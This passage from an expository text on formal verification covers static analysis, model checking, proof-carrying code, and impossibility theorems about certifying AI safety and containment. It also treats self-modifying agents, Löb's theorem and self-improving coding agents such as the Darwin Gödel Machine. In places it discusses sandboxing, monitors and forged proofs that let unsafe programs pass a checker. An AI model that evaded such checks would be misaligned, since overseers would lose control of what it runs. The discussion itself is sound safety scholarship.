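In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2007, first presented in 2003), Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues explain how they reduced the number of false alarms from their analyser, Astrée. They began with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. They traced alarms to their causes and extended the analyser to represent the facts it had been missing, such as limits on the sum or difference of two variables. On their main program of 132,000 lines, false alarms fell from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 in some versions. The invariant that the analyser found for the main loop takes up more than 4.5 megabytes of text. Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas wrote in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics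 Software* that they had to reduce the remaining alarms to zero.

This success depended on the kind of code Airbus writes. The programs don't use recursion or dynamic memory allocation, and they use pointers only to pass arguments to functions. A successor, AstréeA, analyses Airbus software that runs several tasks at once. *INS*, from the French research funding agency ANR, reports that after four years AstréeA could analyse a full program of 1.6 million lines, but with many alarms. An absence of run-time errors also doesn't show that the software steers the aircraft correctly.

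### Bounding the search

A model checker takes a finite model of a system and a property, and explores the states the model can reach. It either confirms that no reachable state violates the property or returns a step-by-step path to one that does. Designers value the path because it shows how the error occurs.

The number of states limits model checkers, as it did for computers with finite memory. A component with 1,000 states is easy to explore, but two of them running side by side can be in a million combined states, and ten can be in 10³⁰. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion. Model checkers reduce it by treating many states as one or by skipping orderings of events that don't affect the result, but in the worst case the number of states to check still grows exponentially with the number of components.

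Users can make the search smaller by limiting the length of the runs. A bounded model checker turns the first k steps of a program into one large formula and uses a solver to find inputs that lead to a violation. A single query covers every possible input, which no set of tests can do for a program with two 64-bit inputs. But the result covers only those k steps. A checker that follows the 32-bit summation loop for 1,000 passes misses the overflow at pass 65,536. The result is a full proof only if the tool also shows that no run exceeds the bound.

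Blanchet and colleagues decided against model checking for the Airbus code. They thought writing a faithful model by hand could take longer than writing the program, and that a mistake in the model could hide one in the code. Representing their loop invariant would also have required tens of thousands of yes-or-no variables, far more than they expected a model checker of the time to handle.

### Checking a proof that someone else supplies

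In the remaining approach, a person or an AI system supplies a proof along with the program, and the tool checks that proof instead of finding one automatically. Undecidability doesn't prevent this, because a proof has finitely many steps and the tool checks them one by one.

The supplier often doesn't have to write out every step of the proof. For the summation loop, the supplier only needs to annotate the program with the invariant and the termination measure n − i, because a tool can do the remaining algebra. Nobody has to trust the annotator, since a false invariant fails the check.

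In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee proposed using this method for code from strangers. In their scheme, proof-carrying code, the author ships a program with a proof of safety, and the recipient needs only a small checker. Cai and colleagues describe two systems that bring the idea to eBPF. When the ordinary verifier cannot establish a safety condition, it records the claim that the program reaches that point and the condition is false. A solver outside the kernel derives a contradiction from the claim, and the kernel checks the derivation. For the 800-byte buffer, the derivation takes 33 steps and 852 bytes, and its central step is u + (800 − u) = 800. Because the numbers have a fixed number of bits, there are finitely many cases, so a proof exists whenever the condition holds. The two systems have let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs it used to reject.

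The kernel's security now depends on the proof checker. When Cai and colleagues studied the existing one, about five thousand lines of C, they found 13 bugs. It accepted some proof steps without checking them, and the researchers were able to forge proofs that would get unsafe programs accepted. A proof in Lean shows that their replacement, Keel, accepts a derivation only if the claim is contradictory, and that it finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. Keel is also 1.3 times as fast as the old checker.

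An AI system can also rewrite a rejected program so that the ordinary verifier accepts it. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) tested this on 75 programs. The verifier's error message marks where it stopped, which can be far from where the fact needed for the proof was lost. When a tool showed where the fact was lost, an AI model repaired 38 of the programs on the first attempt, up from 22. A repair counted only if the kernel's verifier accepted it.

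### How many hard cases the tools can settle

Automated provers can often prove even termination, the original undecidable property. This doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, because a termination prover may return "unknown". Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2006) ran their prover, Terminator, on 23 Windows device drivers of 5,000 to 35,000 lines to check that the drivers always return control to the operating system. It found 8 termination bugs. The running time ranged from 5 seconds to 44 hours.

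Earlier methods looked for a single termination measure, as in the proof for the summation loop. Some loops that always stop don't have one:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    if coin() == "heads":
        x = x - 1
        y = any_number()
    else:
        y = y - 1
```

If a whole-number measure starts at m and falls on every pass, the loop can make at most m passes. But if x is 2 and y is 1, a throw of heads can make y arbitrarily large, so no m is large enough. The loop still stops, because between any two passes either x has dropped or, if every throw was tails, y has.

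*Proving Program Termination* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2011) credits the progress on large programs to a method that combines several measures in this way. The method relies on Ramsey's theorem. If the loop ran forever, each pair of passes could be labeled with a variable that dropped between them, and the theorem guarantees that some infinite series of passes would have the same label on all its pairs. That variable would then drop infinitely often without reaching zero, which no whole number can do. A tool can therefore collect measures one at a time, each for a part of the program, instead of looking for one that covers the whole program.

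An annual competition shows how far fully automatic tools get. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report results on 36,402 tasks with C programs. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per task. A correct proof earned two points and a correctly reported violation one, while a false alarm cost 16 points and a wrong proof 32. These are the winners by category:

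| Category | Winner | Tasks | Solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reaches an error location | CPAchecker | 14,375 | 8,053 | 2 | 0 |
| Memory safety | Symbiotic | 4,145 | 3,834 | 0 | 2 |
| Programs with concurrent threads | Deagle | 3,124 | 2,513 | 1 | 3 |
| No overflow | UParalizer | 8,218 | 6,700 | 0 | 0 |
| Termination | PROTON | 2,146 | 1,780 | 1 | 0 |
| Code from real software systems | Mopsa | 4,394 | 1,920 | 0 | 0 |

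PROTON settled 83% of the termination tasks, while Mopsa settled only 44% of the tasks from real software, which include Linux device drivers. The tools left tasks unsettled because they ran out of time or lacked a suitable method. Undecidability doesn't explain the gap, because every task has a known answer. The few wrong proofs are more worrying, because in each case a tool approved a program that had the fault it was checking for.

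The fifth busy beaver value, 47,176,870, is a harder test because nobody designed the machines involved to be easy to analyse. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) had no single procedure for all of them, so they used a series of programs that answer "halts", "never halts" or "unknown" for each machine, and passed the unknown cases to the next program. Almost all of these programs use abstract interpretation. They look for a set of combinations of tape contents, head position and internal state that includes the starting one, that the machine never leaves, and in which it never halts.

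None of the programs worked on thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The Coq proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

Experts had expected less progress. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady solved it twenty years later, and in 1990 predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. Blanchard and colleagues, who know this history, now predict that nobody will ever prove the six-state value.

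The sixth busy beaver value is still unknown. BusyBeaverWiki reported 2,728 undecided six-state machines in July 2025 and 1,303 by 30 October 2026, or 608 if equivalent machines count once. It also reports that AI has helped more with these machines than it did with five-state ones. In March 2026, according to the same source, Jason Yuen used Claude Opus 4.6 to prove that the last 140 undecided programs in a related problem never halt. The list of undecided six-state machines will probably keep shrinking, but the sixth value depends on every machine on it, including Antihydra and others that pose similar problems in number theory.

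### Designing programs so that they can be verified

Antihydra shows that proofs about short programs are not always easy, so programmers have to write a program with the proof in mind. Omohundro makes this point in reply to the halting objection, arguing that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable.

The halting theorem doesn't rule out a proof for one particular program, and an engineer needs only one program that does the job. Infinitely many programs compute the same thing, and some are much easier to prove correct than others. A program that calculates n(n+1)/2 directly gives the same result as a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n, but its proof needs no invariant or termination measure. The engineer can also refuse any program that comes without a proof. She will reject some safe programs this way, but rejecting a safe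 program doesn't cause an accident.

Some jobs may have no program with a manageable proof. Nobody can write an interpreter for a total language in that language, and a search with a time limit will sometimes stop before it finds the answer. The Airbus programmers did without recursion, and the BMC developers maintain seven programs where they would have preferred one. Cai and colleagues note that a compiler can turn an eBPF program that the verifier accepts into an equivalent one that it rejects. Better tools reduce these difficulties. With proof-carrying code, the programmer can leave the 800-byte buffer program as it is and supply 33 steps of algebra.

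This reply to the undecidability objection is much weaker for neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs score well, and nobody normally chooses those parameters to make an invariant hold. Interval methods also work on networks, but an engineer who gets a false alarm has no specific line of code to rewrite.

She can, however, put the network inside a program designed for verification. The function `simulate`, which appeared in the argument for Rice's theorem, runs a program p without giving it access to real files. A single proof about `simulate` shows that every p, including a neural network that nobody understands, deletes no files while running inside it. But p can't delete a file even when the user wants it to, and the proof doesn't cover any harm that p's output might do once someone reads it or acts on it.

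## Theorems that no procedure can certify every AI as safe

Most people who worry about advanced AI worry about harm in general, which is harder to define than deleting a file. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that even a perfect definition of harm would not help. They assumed that harm to people had been exactly defined, and considered a machine that runs a program R on an input D describing the state of the world, then acts on the result. Containing this machine takes two procedures. `Harm(R, D)` determines whether running R on D would harm anyone, and `Control(R, D)` blocks the run if it would and allows it otherwise.

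Their proof that `Harm` cannot exist uses this program:

```
def halt_harm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm_humans()
```

T is any Turing machine and I is any input for it. T has no contact with the outside world, so it can't hurt anyone while it runs. A working `Harm` would therefore solve the halting problem, by the same argument as for the file-deleting program q.

`Control` has to allow every harmless run, so it must be complete as well as sound. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people must accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" at best. But the theorem doesn't determine which errors occur. A version of `Control` that blocks every run it can't prove harmless still makes errors, but they are all false alarms.

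The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge objected that nobody needs to judge arbitrary programs. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. This is right, but it doesn't address the fact that `halt_harm`, the program used in the impossibility proof, is fixed and only its input varies. No algorithm can tell which of its inputs lead to harm. The same is true of an assistant that runs any code its users send, with full access to the outside world.

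Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate every Turing machine, and that its programming language must contain at least one operation that harms people. These assumptions aren't enough to make it undecidable whether the machine ever does harm. The interpreter `simulate` can run every program and still never deletes a file, and a language with a harmful command also has programs that never use it. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) similarly uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. Some questions about such a system are undecidable, but whether it ever does harm need not be one of them. CSER adds that designers can build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines.

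Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs such as train scheduling, but think that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty can't be restricted in this way. That may be true, but it is a judgement about what useful systems need, and no theorem supports it. They also illustrate the difficulty with the five-state busy beaver. When they wrote, no one knew whether about 40 of the five-state machines halt, but researchers have since settled every case.

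### Building only systems that stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) start from the same theorem in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They assume that someone has supplied a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns True if the output is acceptable. They call a model aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input. No algorithm can decide for every model whether it is aligned, because a model could contain a copy of the algorithm, run it on itself and then do the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, as `contrary` did.

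They propose to start from a finite set of components with proofs, and to combine them only in ways that preserve the proved property. This yields infinitely many systems that are aligned by construction. Their main example puts a model inside a filter:

```
def filtered(i):
    o = model(i)
    if judge(i, o):
        return o
    return fallback(i)
```

Here `fallback` returns some output that the judge accepts for input i. If all three components always stop, the judge accepts every output of `filtered`, and the proof doesn't depend on how the model works. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always stops. A language model stops if its developer limits the length of its answers. An agent that calls a language model in a loop might run forever, so Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

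They also suggest giving the system a utility function with a penalty that grows over time, so that continuing eventually becomes worse than stopping. This safeguard is weaker than the counter, which stops the system whatever its goals are. The penalty only works if the system actually maximises the utility function it was given, and whether a trained model pursues the goal its designers specified is the problem the paper was meant to solve.

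Melo and colleagues write that once a system is guaranteed to halt, its other properties become decidable too. That requires a limit on the inputs as well. Take any program p and input x, and consider this program:

```
def r(n):
    run p on x for at most n steps
    if p has stopped:
        return "bad"
    return "good"
```

The program r stops for every n, and it returns "bad" for some n if and only if p stops on x. So no algorithm can decide, for every program that always stops, whether it ever returns "bad". If inputs are at most L bits long, there are finitely many, and the question becomes decidable. But checking even 2⁸⁰ cases, which Melo and colleagues give as an example of a tractable number, would take 38 million years at a billion per second.

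The filter avoids this search because it checks only the outputs the model produces. But its guarantee is only as good as the judge. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. The judge for that network only has to check that the estimate lies between 0 and 1. Nobody has a comparable judge for whether advice will hurt anyone. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteed halting makes it possible to check alignment but doesn't make a model aligned.

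### When the system rewrites itself

Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking a finite machine proves nothing about the machine it turns into. His June 2026 paper has a static half, about fixed systems, and a dynamic half, about self-modifying ones. In the static half, he combines Rice's theorem with the difficulty of checking large finite machines, and concludes that no general verifier can be sound, complete and fast all at once.

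The dynamic half describes self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version. The main theorem makes three assumptions about this rule:

- The behaviour of the next version depends only on what the current program computes, not on how its code is written.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe next version.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and so does its next version.

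Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the modification leaves the program's safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "has the same safety status after the modification". The first assumption makes this property semantic, the second supplies a program that lacks it, and the third supplies one that has it.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a system's next version will be safe, even if we know the current one is. He infers that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can be certified to stay safe. This doesn't follow from the theorem, and his own example is a counterexample. In it, a program is "safe" if it gives an output for every input, and the modification makes it run forever on every input except 0. Every next version is therefore unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current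 version is safe also knows that the next one won't be. The general question is undecidable only because an algorithm can't tell which programs are safe to begin with.

His conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose each version prints the text of a program that becomes the next version. Printing text deletes no files, so the current version is safe. But checking the next version means determining whether an arbitrary program deletes a file. A company that let a model write its own successor and ran the result unchecked would face this problem.

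The company could instead run each new version inside `simulate`, or only after checking a proof that it deletes no files. Every version would then leave the files alone, even if the system kept changing forever. The property is like a loop invariant, except that each modification preserves it, rather than each pass through a loop. Gumbau Mezquita lists both remedies and their drawbacks. Restricting the modifications rules out some improvements, and checking proofs takes time. If the new version starts work before the check is finished, nobody has certified what it does in the meantime.

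Gumbau Mezquita also proves a theorem about verifiers with limited time. At each stage, the verifier checks a system's outputs on finitely many inputs. He calls it "faithful" if it approves every system whose checked outputs are all correct. For any faithful verifier, he constructs a sequence of systems that behave correctly on the inputs it will check and incorrectly on all others. The verifier approves all of these systems, although they are all unsafe. The table of a thousand stored sums passed a set of tests in the same way.

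This is a sound argument against relying on tests, but Gumbau Mezquita extends it to verification in general, because no verifier can examine infinitely many behaviours. The proof for the summation loop, however, covered infinitely many inputs by reasoning about a few lines of code. A verifier that requires such a proof isn't faithful, because it rejects a program that passes every test but has no such proof. Gumbau Mezquita thinks an unfaithful verifier gives no grounds for trust, but any sound verifier rejects some safe programs.

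His argument against using AI systems to supervise one another has a similar weakness. He argues that a supervisor must be as capable as the system it checks, so it needs a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. But the kernel of a proof assistant can check a proof from a far more capable system.

### A question that an accurate system must leave open

The theorems above concern verifiers that have to judge every system. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, start instead with a single AI system, A, and construct a question that it can't answer. They define three familiar words strictly:

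- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "don't know".
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. In the simplest version of the proof, A always stops and always gives the same answer to the same question. When given a program, it answers "stops", "doesn't stop" or "don't know". The problem that defeats it is this program:

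```
def godel():
    if A(godel) == "stops":
        while True:
            pass
```

If A answers "stops", `godel` runs forever and A is wrong. If A answers "doesn't stop", `godel` stops immediately and A is also wrong. So if A is accurate, it must answer "don't know", and then `godel` stops. A person who assumes A is accurate can follow this reasoning and correctly conclude that `godel` stops. Unlike `halts`, which had to answer every question, A can exist because it is allowed to abstain.

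The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes run forever. Its program receives a written record of a run and checks each step, rather than running A itself. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to the question of whether a program ever enters a harmful state. In another version, A gives probabilities that must be within 0.25 of the truth, and A always abstains on some program that stops with probability at least 0.99. A third version adds a time limit. For any number of steps T, some program has a short proof that it won't stop within T steps, but an accurate A needs almost T steps to say so.

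The person's reasoning proves only that `godel` stops if A is accurate, which A could prove too. She can also assert that `godel` does stop, because her saying so has no effect on the program, whereas A's saying so would make it run forever. If her trust in A is misplaced, her conclusion may be false. Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to rest on tests as well as proofs, so the "provably correct" human solution can depend on a premise that nobody has proved.

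Another AI system, B, can solve `godel` the same way a person can if it assumes that A is accurate. The theorem therefore separates a system from any human or machine that can reason about it from outside. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the arguments of John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who used Gödel's theorem to claim that no machine can match the human mind. They also note that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Retraining A to handle `godel` produces a new system, A′, for which someone can write a new `godel`.

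Proving that A is accurate is especially difficult if A answers "stops" whenever it finds a proof in a theory T that a program stops. An inconsistent T proves everything, including that an endless loop stops, so if A is accurate, T must be consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that A is accurate either, and any proof of A's accuracy needs axioms that T lacks.

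### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a theory can prove little about the reliability of its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, a theory T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" for a statement S only if T also proves S itself.

This follows from Gödel's second theorem. Add "S is false" to T as an axiom, and call the new theory T*. T* contains both "if T proves S, then S is true" and "S is false", so it proves that T doesn't prove S. If T* were inconsistent, T would prove S, because deriving a contradiction from "S is false" proves S. So T* proves its own consistency when it proves that T doesn't prove S. Only an inconsistent theory can do that, so T* is inconsistent and T proves S.

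Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained why this is a problem for self-modifying AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an agent acts only after proving in T that the action is safe, and it wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. The successor will think of actions the agent hasn't considered, so the agent can't check them one by one and needs a general argument. It knows the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe. To conclude that the action is safe, it needs the principle "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".

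By Löb's theorem, T proves this principle only for actions it can already prove safe. If T proved the principle for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including the harmful ones. The agent therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

One way around this is to give the agent a stronger theory, consisting of T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true. The agent can then approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can't approve another that uses T. Each generation has to use a weaker theory than its parent, so a designer who starts n levels above T gets n generations of successors.

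Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered endless sequences of theories in which each theory assumes that whatever the next one proves is true. In one construction, theory number n makes this assumption about theory number n + 1 unless n encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory. If set theory is consistent, each theory can rule out this exception for its own number by a finite calculation, so the assumption applies at every step. They regarded such constructions as only a partial solution, and left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

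The obstacle affects agents that need to trust their successors' judgement in general. It doesn't arise if an agent can prove what it needs without relying on the successor's reasoning. For example, T can prove that a successor running inside `simulate` deletes no files, whatever the successor believes or tries to do. The obstacle also doesn't prevent people from using stronger axioms than the successor's own to check it.

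Self-verification can also require too much computation. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method quickly finds a solution in every case. NP-completeness describes only the worst case, and the solvers inside verification tools often handle large NP-complete problems. Young nevertheless prefers physical limits on what a system can do, because they hold regardless of the state of its software.

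### From proofs to benchmarks

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which changes its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its surroundings, its own code and the utility it is meant to maximise. While it works on its ordinary tasks, it searches for a proof that rewriting part of its code would lead to more expected utility than continuing to search. When it finds one, it makes the change. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search.

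If the axioms are true, every change the machine makes is worth making in expectation. But the machine has to ignore good changes that it can't prove are good, and the Löbian obstacle applies when the new version would also rewrite itself based on proofs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that no feasible implementation existed until powerful language models arrived, and the systems people then built dropped the proofs.

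The best known of these is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Its creators considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how the agent's language model was trained. So they decided to try each change and measure the result.

The system starts with a simple coding agent, a Python program that gives a language model two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The model never changes. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well. The agents added features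 such as better editing tools and the ability to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

The new agent joins the archive as long as it runs and can still edit code, even if it doesn't score higher than its parent. The score fell twice, in rounds 4 and 56, on the way to the best agent for SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. A Gödel machine could have taken those steps only by proving in advance that they would lead to better results later.

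*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the system. In the 2025 version, a fixed, handwritten procedure turned an agent's test results into instructions for the next change. In the new version, DGM-H, agents can also rewrite that procedure. The table gives both systems' scores.

| System | Test | First agent | Best later agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
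| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot (programming in several languages), 50 tasks | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| DGM-H | Polyglot, all tasks | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| DGM-H | Predicting whether a conference accepts a paper | 0% | 71.0% |
| DGM-H | Designing rewards for training a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's two results on Polyglot show a weakness of accepting changes based on tests. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks on which the system had compared agents, but only 30.7% of the full set. Some of its apparent advantage came from being good at those particular tasks, or from luck. The first agent's 0% for predicting acceptances is also misleading, because the agent gave its answers in the wrong format. On that test and the robot test, the DGM-H scores are medians over five runs on tasks kept out of training.

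Other successors score higher. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on a 60-task selection from SWE-bench. Its developers proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew exactly how well each agent's descendants would perform could simulate a Gödel machine. Their own system can only estimate this from tests. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a later system with 78.3% on the same 60 tasks. These systems use different language models, so their scores don't show which method of self-improvement is best.

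None of these scores measures an agent's safety. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers warn that changes made only to raise a benchmark score could introduce security flaws or unwanted behaviour, and that repeated rounds could make these problems worse. They ran every agent in a sandbox with a time limit, monitored the changes, and found no harmful behaviour. In the main experiments of both papers, the agents could not change the rule for choosing parents.

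A developer could combine proofs and tests by insisting on a proof for the sandbox, as with `simulate`, and relying on benchmarks for everything inside it. Proving that a change will make an agent better at programming requires a mathematical account of programming tasks and of the language model, which nobody has.

### Which theorems bind a particular system

Alfonseca and colleagues, Melo and colleagues, and the static half of Gumbau Mezquita's work prove that no procedure can correctly judge every program, or every input to a program that runs arbitrary code. Gumbau Mezquita's dynamic theorem also concerns an algorithm that has to give an answer for every program. These results don't constrain an engineer who designs one system, because she can choose the program, limit its inputs, decide which modifications to allow, and reject any design she can't prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem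 about faithful verifiers does constrain her if she relies on tests alone, because for any finite set of tests, some unsafe system would pass them all.

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem and Löb's theorem apply to particular systems, however carefully designed. No accurate system can give the right answer about its own `godel` program, and no consistent theory of the kind Löb considered can prove that everything it proves is true. These theorems limit what a system can establish about itself, its successors and programs that refer to it, but they don't prevent an engineer from proving, with axioms she chooses, that the system never deletes a file.

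Gumbau Mezquita's and Young's results on computational hardness concern the worst case, so they don't determine whether a particular system can feasibly be verified. One system may be easy to verify while another of the same size is practically impossible to, and an engineer has to attempt the proof to find out which kind she has.

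## Whether people face the same limits, and what follows

Nobody has proved that the engineer herself is correct, yet people rely on her work. The parity argument starts from this observation and has four steps:

1. No person or machine can decide, for every program, whether it is correct.
2. People still write, use and rely on software that nobody has proved correct, and they rely on one another without any proof.
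3. So a proof of correctness is not a precondition for intelligence.
4. Nor is it a precondition for safe use.

The first premise goes further than Turing's halting theorem, which covers only algorithms. Someone who follows fixed rules is carrying out an algorithm, so the theorem applies to her. But mathematicians invent new methods, and some philosophers have argued that the theorem therefore doesn't apply to them.

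### Turing's plea for fair play

Turing answered an argument of this kind in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (2004). According to the argument, no machine can separate provable formulas from unprovable ones in some logical systems, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. A mathematician faced with such a formula, on this view, would look for new methods of proof and ought to reach a decision eventually.

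Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. It could give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer, but a mathematician also makes blunders when trying out new techniques. We tend to overlook those and let her try again, while the machine "would probably be allowed no mercy". Turing concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is not claimed to be infallible.

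People also have to choose between not answering and guessing. Asked whether the six-state machine Antihydra ever stops, a person can decline to answer or guess that it never does, which is very probably right.

Turing also expected machines to find new methods. He imagined one that alters its own instructions beyond recognition and still does useful work, like a pupil who adds a great deal to what his master taught him. Such a machine would need training, as a mathematician does, and contact with people so that it could adapt to their standards.

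In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing called the argument from logic the "mathematical objection". He replied that its supporters had asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. A person may feel superior to a machine that fails on a question designed to defeat it, but some other machine can answer that question, and no one can outdo all machines at once. Turing also allowed for machines that work even though their builders can't satisfactorily describe how, because they found the design largely by experiment, a description that fits today's neural networks well.

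### Lucas, Penrose and the word "if"

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas gave the best-known version of the opposing case in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). His argument uses the program g from the proof of Gödel's second theorem. If the theory T is consistent, g runs forever, but T cannot prove that it does. Lucas held that a person can see that g runs forever, so her mind is not a machine whose reasoning T describes. Since T could be any consistent theory that includes arithmetic, he concluded that her mind is not a machine at all.

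But the person has seen only that g runs forever if T is consistent, and T proves that too. To drop the "if", she has to know that T is consistent. Hardly anyone doubts that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but Lucas needs consistency for a theory that describes everything a human mathematician could establish, and nobody has written such a theory down. Confidence in a theory is weak evidence that it is consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years on a set of axioms for arithmetic and believed in them until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction. If a person's reasoning follows some consistent T, Gödel's second theorem implies that she cannot prove T's consistency by that same reasoning.

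Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that a person might be a machine and be unable to find out which one. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel said that either the human mind surpasses every machine, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind can ever solve. He leaned towards the first possibility but didn't think he had proved it.

The physicist Roger Penrose developed Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argued that mathematicians can't be using an algorithm that they could know to be sound, because they would then see the truth of a statement the algorithm can't prove. They might still be using an algorithm whose soundness they can't establish, or one that makes mistakes. Penrose thought both possibilities implausible, but this is a judgement about mathematicians and doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem.

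The phrase "what mathematicians can correctly prove" also leads to a contradiction. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, shows this with the sentence "No human can correctly prove that this sentence is true". If the sentence were false, some human could correctly prove it, and it would be true. So it must be true. But a human has just proved it, which makes it false. He draws on a 1998 article by LaForte, Hayes and Ford, who traced attempts to refute machine intelligence with Gödel's theorem to the same kind of incoherence.

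The parity argument would hold even if Lucas and Penrose were right that human insight goes beyond any machine. That claim is much weaker than saying human insight can determine, for every program, whether it halts, and nobody has yet determined this for the program Antihydra.

### Charlesworth's theorem

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent theories, and people are not consistent. Charlesworth therefore looked for a limit that holds for reasoners who make mistakes. He published his Comprehensibility Theorem in 2006, and the 2014 article explains it through a game. Two players receive the same program, and each may answer "halts" or "doesn't halt", or give no answer. A player wins by being right when the other is wrong. She can also win by being right, proving it, and proving that the other player won't give the right answer.

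Suppose one player is a piece of software, S. A program called `checkmate` defeats S much as `godel` defeated Panigrahy and Sharan's system, by running S on `checkmate` itself and doing the opposite of whatever S answers. `godel` stops if the system abstains by returning "don't know", but S abstains by never answering, so `checkmate` runs forever. S has then failed to give the correct answer, "doesn't halt".

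To win, the opponent, A, has to know which of these cases has occurred. Charlesworth assumes that A can prove three things about S:

- for each program, whether S gives a wrong answer about it;
- what S's answer is, whenever this has a proof;
- that any output from S is an attempt to answer the question.

Suppose A proves that S gives no wrong answer about `checkmate`. Then S gives no answer, since any answer would be wrong, and A can conclude that `checkmate` runs forever. If A proves that S's answer is wrong, A can find out what S answered and give the opposite answer. So if A can prove either of these facts about S, A can also prove that S lacks A's ability to solve halting problems. This holds whether A is a person, a machine or a team of both, even if A is wrong about everything else.

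So A cannot prove all this about an exact simulation of itself, because the simulation would have A's ability. Donald Knuth wrote that we don't really understand something until we have expressed it as an algorithm. Charlesworth argues that if full understanding requires deductions about such a program, no human or artificial agent can fully understand itself. He takes no position on Knuth's view, and states that his theorem doesn't show that human-level AI is impossible.

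This limit applies equally to people and machines, as the parity argument requires. But it has little bearing on safety, because the three assumptions are so strong. For example, if S always answers "halts", identifying its wrong answers means solving the halting problem, but an engineer doesn't need to identify them to prove that S deletes no files.

Size may be a more serious obstacle than logic. Cherniak (1988) argued in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* that a program for the whole human mind would be so unlike familiar software that nobody could reasonably establish that it modeled the mind correctly and completely.

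### Proofs that people got wrong

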